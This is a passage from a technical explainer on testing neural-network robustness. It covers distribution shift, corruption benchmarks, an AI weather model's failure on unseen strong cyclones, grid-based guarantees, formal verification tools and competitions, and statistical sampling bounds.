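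On this evidence, true interactions cause a minority of joint failures, perhaps one in six, but these are the failures that single-change scores can't predict. A tester who uses the additive rule to choose combinations should therefore reserve some joint runs for combinations it predicts will pass.

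## Does either test predict behaviour under distribution shift?

Gradients and grid tests predict how a model will behave under distribution shift only when the shift resembles the changes they cover. A gradient can predict the effect of very small changes to the inputs, and a grid can predict the effect of larger ones if its designer included them. Neither test accounts for changes in how often each kind of input occurs, and neither is much use for predicting behaviour on kinds of input that nobody thought to test.

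### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a network identifies vehicles in photographs from traffic cameras. Its inputs can shift in three ways:

| Shift | Example | Input gradients | Scenario grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input is altered | A new lens blurs all the photographs | Useful if the blur is very slight | Useful if blur is a factor |
| The mix of inputs changes | Winter brings more night photographs | The same as before at every photograph | The same result as before for every photograph |
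| New kinds of input appear | Electric scooters reach the city | Measured at the wrong inputs | Useful only if someone added scooters |

A change in the mix of inputs can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the network is right about 99% of daytime photographs and 60% of night photographs. If 95% of the photographs are daytime ones, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%. If the split becomes 50/50, accuracy falls to 79.5%, even though no individual photograph has changed.

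Input gradients can't measure this fall in accuracy. The gradient at a photograph depends only on the network and that photograph, and neither has changed. The average gradient over all the photographs may change, but not necessarily in step with accuracy. If the network is confidently wrong about night photographs, its loss may be flatter around them than around daytime ones, so the average gradient could shrink while errors increase.

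A tester who keeps separate results for each group can predict the fall in accuracy exactly, provided that accuracy within the groups stays at 99% and 60%. The tester also has to know which groups matter. If w is the share of night photographs, overall accuracy is 0.99 − 0.39w. This is a straight line, so its slope is the same for small and large changes in w.

### Small shifts and the average gradient

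For shifts that alter the inputs, a mathematical theory extends the gradient from one input to a whole collection. It measures the size of a shift by the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement that turns one collection of inputs into another. An attacker with a budget δ may move each input by a different amount, as long as the root mean square of the movements is at most δ (for order p = 2) or no input moves further than δ (for p = ∞).

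Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, calculated how fast the worst-case average loss V grows with the budget:

V(δ) = V(0) + δ (E‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*^q)^(1/q) + o(δ)

E is the average over the data, ‖·‖\* is the dual norm from the second section, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and o(δ) is an error that shrinks faster than δ. When p is 2, q is also 2, and the growth rate is the root mean square of the gradient lengths.

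If two images have loss gradients of lengths 1 and 3 and the budget is 0.1, the growth rate is √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.24, so the average loss rises by about 0.224. The attacker does this by moving the first image by 0.045 and the second by 0.134. If each image could move by at most 0.1, the average loss would rise by 0.2.

The theorem requires p to be finite and greater than 1, and the loss to have a continuous gradient that doesn't grow too fast for inputs far from the origin. In V, the engineer can also re-optimise the model against the worst shift, so the theorem also requires the best models for small budgets to approach a best model for the original data as the budget shrinks. Bartl and colleagues found that this retraining brings no first-order benefit beyond choosing, among equally good models for the original data, the one with the smallest growth rate.

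The growth rate depends on where the data are. In the two-strength example from the first section, with the loss set to minus the margin, the rate is 0.14 if every image starts at the origin, with no blur or rotation. The rate is 3.3 if the images are spread evenly over all combinations of the two strengths, because about a third of them then lie on the steep side of the kink. A tester who has only clean images would therefore badly underestimate the effect of moving them all to full blur and full rotation.

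Changes in the mix need a different measure. Relative entropy compares how much weight two distributions give to the same inputs, so it describes reweighting but can't describe inputs that are missing from the data. Bartl and colleagues quote an earlier result by Lam for this measure. If the relative entropy is at most δ², the worst-case average loss rises by about

δ √(2 Var(ℓ))

This rate contains the variance of the loss but no gradient. For the traffic cameras, with each group's error rate as the loss, the formula predicts that the overall error rate rises by 1.7 percentage points when the share of night photographs goes from 5% to 10%. The actual rise is 1.95 points. When the share goes from 5% to 50%, the formula predicts a rise of 11 points, and the actual rise is 17.55.

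### Applying the theory to image classifiers

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, applied the theory to CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. They replaced the condition on the gradient with a Lipschitz condition on the loss, which better suits networks with kinks. They also turned the formula into an attack that includes the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as special cases.

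The networks kept an average accuracy of 57.66% when AutoAttack could change each pixel of each image by up to 8/255. Accuracy fell to 45.46% when Bai and colleagues let their attack divide the same budget unevenly between images (p = 2). An image that is already close to being misclassified needs only a small change, which leaves more of the budget for the others.

The attack worked this well with only one of the three losses tested, the one that ignores images the network already gets wrong. With a standard loss from AutoAttack, the networks kept 79.00% accuracy. That can't be the worst case, because the uneven budget allows every perturbation that the per-image limit allows.

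Bai and colleagues also used the growth rate to estimate how much of its accuracy a network must keep:

share kept ≥ 1 − δΥ / (W − V)

Here Υ is the growth rate, W is the average loss on misclassified images and V is the average loss on all images. If W is 3, V is 0.6 and δΥ is 0.6, the network keeps at least 75% of its accuracy. Computing the bounds for a batch of 100 images took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, while AutoAttack took about 3 to 40 minutes.

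The formula omits the o(δ) error, so it is reliable only for small budgets. At 8/255, the lower bound for some networks was higher than their actual accuracy under attack. The derivation also assumes that a small shift can rarely change an answer, which is part of what a tester wants to find out. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their results are valid for small attacks and that some users may apply them too widely.

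Ordinary shifts are not small on this scale. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the pixel range changes every value by about three times 8/255, yet a person would still recognise the image easily. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the theory beyond first-order terms, but higher derivatives at the data can't reveal a distant kink either.

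The theory doesn't cover changes in the proportions of labels, however large the budget. Bai and colleagues set the distance between images with different labels to infinity, so that an attacker can't change what an image shows. A data set with 60% cats is therefore infinitely far from one with 50% cats.

Even the gap between a sample and the population it comes from may be too large. Bai and colleagues use a general bound on this gap that is proportional to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number of values in each image. With 3,072 values per image, the bound for 50,000 images is only 0.35% smaller than the bound for one image. They mention other work that avoids this problem under extra conditions.

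### Corruption benchmarks as grids

Engineers usually test larger shifts with corruption benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the standard format, a grid of corruption types and severities from 1 to 5. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) applied 19 corruption types at five severities to 849 multiple-choice questions about images, and tested 13 models on the resulting 80,655 altered questions.

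The benchmark applies one corruption at a time so that any change can be traced to it. If we treat each corruption as a factor with six levels, including zero, the benchmark runs 96 of about 609 trillion combinations. It is a one-at-a-time test with finite steps, so it misses failures that occur only when corruptions are combined.

Benchmarks of this kind usually report average accuracy, which can hide failures. Sui and colleagues found that mild corruption sometimes raised a model's accuracy while its probabilities for the possible answers became less reliable. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 clean questions correctly, and a slight blur makes it get five of those wrong but seven others right. Accuracy rises to 82%, but the model answers only 75 questions correctly both with and without the blur.

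The choice of questions also shifts the mix. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and favoured those on which three small models changed their answers as severity increased. This left more charts, maps and web pages and fewer driving scenes, so a benchmark score does not estimate accuracy for any particular group of users. The filter also compares answers only between severities. If a model answers a question correctly on the clean image but gives the same wrong answer at every severity of every corruption, the question counts as unresponsive and drops out, even though it is highly fragile.

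### Do gains on synthetic changes carry over to natural ones?

Synthetic changes such as blur can't easily reproduce the differences that arise when photographs are collected in another country or year. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic changes carried over to natural ones. That robustness often carried over little or not at all. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, improving robustness to natural changes in several cases but leaving most of the performance gap.

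Their comparison allowed for the tendency of more accurate models to do better on every test. Suppose models with 75% accuracy on the original test usually get 63% on newly collected photographs. If training on blurred images raises a model's accuracy under blur by ten points, but the model still scores 75% and 63% on the other two tests, the training has not improved its robustness to the natural shift.

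*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites more favourable evidence from a 2021 study by Hendrycks and others, in which common perturbations could improve classifiers' robustness to new distributions. The two findings are compatible, because "often little" allows exceptions. Both concern classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so an engineer with a current model should repeat the comparison on natural photographs instead of assuming either result.

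### Common perturbations and vision foundation models

Many systems now share one large network that turns an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classification. Liu and colleagues measured how far nine common perturbations move the embeddings of six such networks, four from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINO v2 family. They tested each perturbation at five evenly spaced strengths. In a check with JPEG compression on one network, five such strengths gave a result close to the limiting value, while random sampling needed about 20.

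An average similarity between the original embedding and the altered ones can hide a single bad strength. Suppose three of four altered versions keep the original embedding and the fourth turns it by 60 degrees. The average cosine similarity is 0.875, which looks mild. Liu and colleagues instead use the least similar pair, which has a cosine of 0.5 here. Their preferred measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, and it is 0.5 in this example. (Every embedding has length 1, so the radius can't exceed 1.)

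The ball's radius captures spread in several directions. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle give a radius of 1, the maximum, while the measure based on the least similar pair gives only 0.75 out of 1. But the two measures can rarely disagree by much, because a standard result in geometry puts the radius between 0.5 and about 0.71 times the largest distance between two embeddings. Most of the advantage over an average comes from searching for the worst strength, whichever measure is used.

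No network was the most robust to everything. On ImageNet photographs, a large CLIP network was more robust to JPEG compression than a DINO v2 network of the same design, with an average radius of 0.084 against 0.038. The DINO v2 network was more robust to defocus blur, with an average radius of 0.146 against 0.108.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks are generally not robust. The radii alone don't establish this, since a radius of 0.084 means that no two embeddings of the image are more than about 10 degrees apart. Whether that matters depends on the margin of the classifier that uses them. The accuracy figures are more informative:

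| Images | CLIP, no task-specific training | DINO v2 with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast change | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. Liu and colleagues fitted the line on half of the images and predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors. A tester doesn't need labels to compute the radius, so this method could help estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled photographs. However, Liu and colleagues predicted accuracy under the same perturbations they had used to measure the radius. A radius measured under blur may not predict accuracy on a new kind of object.

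### A weather model that had never met a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a distribution shift. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the records. The team removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the 1979 to 2015 data used to train FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, then tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

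They judged a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. Category 3 to 5 storms correspond roughly to pressures below 988 hPa, and Category 5 to pressures below 970 hPa. They prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each:

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All data | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
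| All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed | Much too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the Western Pacific | Tested there: weaker than with all data, but the storms did intensify |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the North Atlantic | Tested there: likewise |

Removing the strong cyclones also removed a quarter of the training samples. This loss of data was not the cause, since networks trained with samples removed at random did as well as those trained on all the data.

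In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by about 140 km/h in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of the storm with each training set, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting states. When the training set included all the data, almost every forecast reached a pressure below 970 hPa. When it excluded strong cyclones, every forecast had the storm weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone who relied on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

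Ordinary tests would not have found the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others. Starting from a weak storm, these networks predicted some strengthening for about a day, but the predicted strengthening nearly stopped as the real pressure approached 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues did not measure gradients, but a first-order estimate from the slope at a weaker storm would probably have missed this flattening.

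The range of a single variable in the training data is a poor guide to whether a case is new to a network. The reduced training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so the networks had trained on pressures that low. But those storms draw their energy from a different process and have a different relation between pressure and wind, and they didn't help the networks predict strong tropical cyclones. Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, and for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks that had never trained on a strong cyclone there did about as well as those trained on all the data.

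Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other weather models because the models learn in similar ways, but they tested only one. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer models on 178 cyclones. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, located about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025 more accurately than a leading physics-based system, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak at short and medium range. These models had trained on strong cyclones, so we can't tell from these results whether newer designs can extrapolate to storms stronger than any in their data. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which physics-based forecasts did better than AI forecasts on record-breaking weather.

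### Finding the factors that a grid leaves out

A grid covers only the shifts that its designer turned into factors. In the weather example, a tester could vary pressure, wind and temperature separately over their normal ranges and never produce a cyclone, because a cyclone is a coordinated pattern in all of them. The tester would need "cyclone strength" as a factor, with levels beyond the strongest storm in the training data, and a reliable way to generate such storms.

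Gradient search can supply some candidates. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradients through a weather model to make small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar extremes starting from four other hurricanes. But a learned model may be wrong about conditions that are new to it, so a tester should check any storm it generates with a physics-based simulation before treating the result as a correct answer.

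Data from actual use are the best source of factors that nobody thought of. For the traffic cameras, an engineer could sample photographs each week, label them and group the errors by what they have in common. If many errors involve headlights reflected in wet roads, the engineer can add reflections to the grid at levels that match the photographs. The same sample gives the current share of night photographs, w, for the formula 0.99 − 0.39w. It also shows whether a factor's range is too narrow, for instance if the cameras produce stronger blur than the grid includes.

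The sample should include photographs that the network classified with high confidence, since it can also be highly confident when it misclassifies a new kind of input. The sample can still miss rare conditions. If a condition affects one photograph in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing no affected photographs.

Field data can also correct the model itself. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general atmospheric data. The paper reports that the model forecasts storm strength better than a specialised regional model, despite using much coarser input data. This is good evidence that earlier models forecast poorly partly because they lacked data, but a storm stronger than any in the database would again be a new kind of input.

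## Can a passed grid be turned into a guarantee?

A tester can turn a passed grid into a guarantee by also proving a limit on how far the margin can fall between grid points. This is practical for two or three factors if the margin has no very steep drops. For more factors, or for thousands of pixels, testers use verification programs that bound the margin over whole regions, but these programs can run out of time even on small networks.

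On its own, a passed grid proves only that the model passes at the grid's points. This is a guarantee if those points make up the whole perturbation set. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), a draft international standard, gives the example of testing whether changing one pixel to any value could change the label of an image that a network labels "car". A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels allows 784 × 255 = 199,920 such changes. At 1,000 runs per second, testing them all takes under four minutes, and if they all pass, no one-pixel failure exists for that image. Changing two pixels gives about 20 billion combinations, which would take more than seven months to test at the same speed.

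Angles and blur strengths vary continuously, so no list of points can include every value.

### How close together must the points be?

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the grid points are a distance h apart in every factor. Any combination of strengths is then within h/2 of some grid point in every factor at once. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin in the maximum norm, which limits how fast the margin can change when all the strengths move together. Between grid points, the margin can fall by at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest one, so no failure exists anywhere if

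every grid margin > Lh/2

If a model has the same L as the two-strength example, 8.2, and its grid margins are all at least 0.5, the grid spacing must be less than 1/8.2, or about 0.122. Nine points per axis are 0.125 apart, which is slightly too far, so the tester needs ten.

| Factors | Runs if L stays at 8.2 | Runs if each factor adds 4.1 to L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 million | 309 million |
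| 10 | 10 billion | About 2 × 10^16 |

The last column is often more realistic. In the maximum norm, L allows for every factor doing harm at once, so it tends to grow as the tester adds factors.

The tester can reduce the number of runs by placing the points at the centres of equal cells instead of including the ends of each range. Nine points per axis are then enough, so two factors take 81 runs and ten take about 3.5 billion. It also helps to know how steep the margin is in each factor. If L_i is the steepest slope for factor i and h_i is its spacing, the condition becomes

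every grid margin > ½ Σ L_i h_i

With slopes of 7.2 and 1 instead of 4.1 each, a 12-by-4 grid is enough and takes 48 runs instead of 100. Engstrom and colleagues' 775-point grid has 31 angles but only five levels for each shift. If the margin is equally steep in all three factors when each is scaled to its full range, the two shifts account for 94% of the right-hand side, so a tester who wants a guarantee should add shift levels before adding angles.

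A valid L also makes it safe to limit grid refinement to places where the margin is low. With one factor, no failure lies between two neighbouring points a distance h apart if their margins add up to more than Lh. For points 1/9 apart with L = 8.2, Lh is about 0.91, so margins of 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 1.1, mean that the gap needs no more points.

A tight upper bound on L is hard to find. A bound three times too high multiplies the number of runs by about 9 for two factors and 729 for six. The steepest slope in a sample can't serve as the bound, because the margin may change faster elsewhere. If the margin jumps, no L exists.

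### Bounding a whole cell

Verification programs avoid a single L for the whole perturbation set by calculating what the network can do in one region, or cell, at a time. They usually work like this:

1. Start with the range of each input over the cell, and calculate from it the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer can take. Repeat this layer by layer until there is a lower bound on the margin.
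2. If the bound is above zero, the whole cell is safe.
3. If it isn't, run the network at some points in the cell. If one fails, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the cell and repeat for each part. Stop with a proof when no undecided cells remain.

The bound in the first step is never too high, but it can be much too low. Suppose the margin depends on one strength a:

m(a) = 0.5 + max(0, 4a − 1) − max(0, 4a − 2)

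Its true minimum is 0.5. The simplest kind of bound, interval arithmetic, treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary separately:

| Range of a | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Lower bound on margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1.5 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
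| 0.75 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | Safe |

The bound of −1.5 combines the lowest value of the first ReLU with the highest value of the second, but these two values can't occur at the same strength. After two rounds of splitting, the program has a proof for every strength from 0 to 1.

Better methods track how the units vary together. Between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs are active and their difference is always 1, so a method that carries straight-line formulas through the network finds a margin of 1.5 there and doesn't need the second split. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured the benefit of this kind of tracking on a standard CIFAR-10 network. Intervals alone proved 13.0% of their queries about changes to a few pixels. DeepZ, which tracks some of the dependence between units, proved 54.3% and took about 17% longer. The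 remaining queries were undecided, so the network may still be robust on them.

Das and colleagues call a ReLU *stable* over a cell if it is always on or always off there. A stable ReLU adds no error to the bounds, but the program has to approximate an unstable one. Instead of splitting the inputs, a program can split on the unstable ReLUs, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. This is more practical when thousands of pixels can change, although 20 unstable ReLUs can still produce over a million cases.

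Some programs are *complete*, meaning that with unlimited time they always find a proof or a counterexample. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete programs to estimate the largest change to each image that the network can provably withstand. They repeatedly narrowed a range of candidate sizes. A proof at one size also holds for every smaller size, and a counterexample also applies to every larger one, so they tested several sizes in parallel and cancelled runs that an earlier answer had made unnecessary.

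### Rotations and other geometric changes

A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover a rotation, because a slight turn can change a pixel at the edge of a line from black to white. Letting every pixel take any value would cover rotations, but would also include images that look nothing like the original. Geometric certification programs therefore calculate which values each pixel can take over a range of angles.

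Even then, the ranges include impossible images. Suppose a single white pixel on a black background moves sideways by a fraction t of a pixel, and the software interpolates. The original pixel then has brightness 1 − t and its neighbour has brightness t, so the two add up to 1. If t can be anything from 0 to 1, both pixels range from 0 to 1, and those ranges include an image in which both are black. If the tester splits the range of t into ten equal parts, the two values add up to between 0.9 and 1.1 in every part, so the ranges include far fewer impossible images.

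Das and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Balunovic and others for this approach of splitting the range of a geometric change. In their own study, they combined rotations of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1% on images of handwritten digits. They split each range into equal parts:

| Parts per factor | Queries per image | Width of each part, rotation |
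|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 1 degree |
| 6 | 216 | 0.67 degrees |
| 8 | 512 | 0.5 degrees |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.4 degrees |

A query takes more work than running the network at a grid point, but if all 1,000 queries succeed, no combination in the three ranges can cause a failure. But the ranges are narrow. Covering rotations of up to 30 degrees, as in Engstrom and colleagues' tests, would take 15 times as many parts of the same width, and so 15,000 queries per image.

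Neighbouring cells often produce similar ranges inside the network, and *proof sharing* uses this similarity. After proving one cell, the program widens the ranges at some layer as far as the rest of the proof allows and stores the result as a template. If a later cell's ranges at that layer fit inside the template, the program can skip the remaining layers. A template that covers many different cells has to allow for all their unstable ReLUs, which can make it too loose to prove.

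Das and colleagues timed proof sharing on changes to a few pixels. An earlier method that always used the same layers slowed verification by up to 14% when few cells fitted its templates. Their program, FastCert, first tries a small sample of queries and uses templates only where they seem worthwhile. Compared with verification without sharing, FastCert ranged from 4% slower to 2.1 times as fast. This speedup is useful, but it offsets little of the growth in queries as factors are added. With ten parts per factor, going from three factors to four multiplies the number of queries by ten.

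The same experiments used a more powerful way to reduce the number of queries. A digit of 784 pixels has about 80 million possible groups of three pixels. A proof that 100 particular pixels can all change freely also covers the 161,700 groups of three among them, so about 500 such proofs could in principle cover them all. In practice more are needed, because the sets overlap and the program has to use smaller sets when it can't prove a large one. Covering arrays shorten grids in a similar way, but each of their tests covers only one combination of values, while each query here covers every value of the chosen pixels.

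### How large are the networks that programs can verify?

The main public comparison of verification programs is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT.

The largest network they describe is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its verification problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A network with many parameters can be easy to verify if only a few inputs may change, so these problems don't show that proofs for networks of this size are routine. The competition's transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers, and classify about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their problems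 allow changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, an eighth of the usual limit in attack studies.

Bosman and colleagues write that verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. Complete verification took too long to give them dependable results even on some networks that classify CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs. So an engineer can hope to certify a small controller or image classifier, but not a large language model.

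### Can a certificate be wrong?

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but a program that could guess right more than 93.75% of the time would still gain points by guessing on problems it couldn't solve.

Mistakes are also hard to detect because the organisers generally don't know the right answers. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a failure must supply an input that causes it. If a failure exists but no program finds it, a false claim of safety counts as correct.

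Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, addressed this by designing problems with known answers. Their framework, VeriStressGT, builds networks that are safe for mathematical reasons but hard to verify. One design uses pairs of ReLUs like the one in the worked example above. They gave 225 of these problems to five verifiers, with a limit of ten minutes each:

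| Verifier | Proved safe | Wrongly reported a failure | Timed out or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

False reports of failure were rare. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to rounding, for example when the allowed change was 99.9% of the distance to a real failure. These 225 problems couldn't reveal the more dangerous mistake of reporting a fragile network as safe, because every network in them was supposed to be safe.

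A separate set of fragile networks did reveal such a mistake in a popular verifier. To prove an image safe, a verifier has to rule out every wrong class. This one checked the classes in turn but, under certain settings, appeared to report only the result for the last. If an earlier class could score higher than the correct one and the last could not, the verifier reported the network as safe. The developers have since fixed the bug.

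The known answers in VeriStressGT aren't all equally certain. For 22 of the 225 problems, Troxell and colleagues used a numerical search from 50 random starting points to check that the margin never reaches zero. That search can miss a failure, as gradient attacks can. The timeouts may also overstate how hard the problems are for α,β-CROWN, because it is designed for GPUs and the experiments used only CPUs.

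The verifiers also performed poorly on trained networks. On 90 problems from an older benchmark of handwritten digits, none of the five solved more than 47 within six minutes. To measure how loose the interval bounds were, Troxell and colleagues divided the gap between the lowest margin in a sample and the lower bound by the size of that margin. In the worked example, the gap is 2 and the margin is 0.5, which gives 4. For 16 of the 90 problems, the result was at least 200,000.

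Rounding may also mean that a proof doesn't hold for the deployed system. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds at every step. Their competition now accepts a counterexample only if it exactly meets the conditions when the organisers run the network on a fixed software version. An engineer can allow for rounding by using the verifier to prove that the margin stays above a small positive number instead of zero.

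Even a correct certificate applies only to the changes it was computed for. Separate certificates for blur and for rotation don't rule out a failure when the two are combined, so the engineer needs a certificate that covers combinations of blur and rotation.

### What random samples can guarantee

A tester who can't obtain a certificate can still make a statistical claim. If a share p of all the changes in a stated distribution cause failure, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)^n, as with worst-of-k. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

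p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1,000 draws all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of changes cause failure. The claim needs no Lipschitz constant, so it applies equally to a model with jumps or to one that the tester can only query.

The result doesn't rule out a failure. In the version of the two-strength example where only 0.18% of the square fails, 1,000 draws would all pass about one time in six. The tester would then correctly report a failing share of at most 0.3%, even though full blur with full rotation always breaks the model.

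The claim also depends on the distribution of the draws, which may not match the conditions of use. The tester can allow for this by setting a bound on how much the two distributions differ. If no group of combinations is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failing share in use is at most ten times as high, or 3%.

The tester must also fix n in advance and count every failure. With one failure in n draws, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. An engineer who repairs the model after a failure needs a new sample, because passing the old one may show only that the repair worked on those cases.

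A certificate covers one input, but a tester could draw 3,000 photographs at random and try to certify each one, counting any timeout as a failure. If every proof succeeds, then with 95% confidence the model is robust over the whole perturbation set for at least 99.9% of photographs from the same source. Bosman and colleagues offer some evidence that such results carry over to new images. They tested 12 networks for handwritten digits, and the sizes of perturbation to which these were provably robust did not differ significantly between training and test images.

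| Evidence | What it establishes | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one input | The slope of the margin at that input | One forward and one backward pass | Kinks and jumps further away |
| Passed grid | The model passes at every grid point | N^n runs for n factors with N levels | Failures between the points |
| n random draws without a failure | With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of changes fail under the stated distribution | n runs for any number of factors | Rare failures, and conditions that are more common in use than in the test |
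| Certificate | No failure exists in the perturbation set for that input | From seconds to a timeout with no answer | Other inputs and changes, and errors in the verifier |

### What the international standard asks for

The ISO/IEC draft similarly distinguishes statistics from proof. It says statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps performing under varying conditions, but uses the word "proving" only for formal analysis. ISO/IEC published the final standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, in August 2023, and BSI's catalogue lists it as current. Part 1 of the series is a 2021 technical report that surveys a wider range of techniques for assessing robustness.

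In the ISO/IEC draft, the engineer writes a mathematical model that captures all the system's possible behaviour, states the requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An engineer who reports certified accuracy should give the number of inconclusive cases separately, since they may be safe or fragile.

The engineer also has to describe the domain, the set of inputs the network may receive. In one of the draft's examples, the requirements for a face detector include faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels and limits on the camera angle. These requirements play the same role as the factor ranges of a grid.

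The draft has separate criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. It defines sensitivity as how much the output varies when the input changes by any amount, so an engineer can't meet that criterion by reporting only a gradient.

The draft covers robustness from design through operation, including how it changes once the system is in use. Retraining a network, or rounding its weights to save memory, produces a different function, so the old certificates no longer apply and the engineer has to run the verification again.
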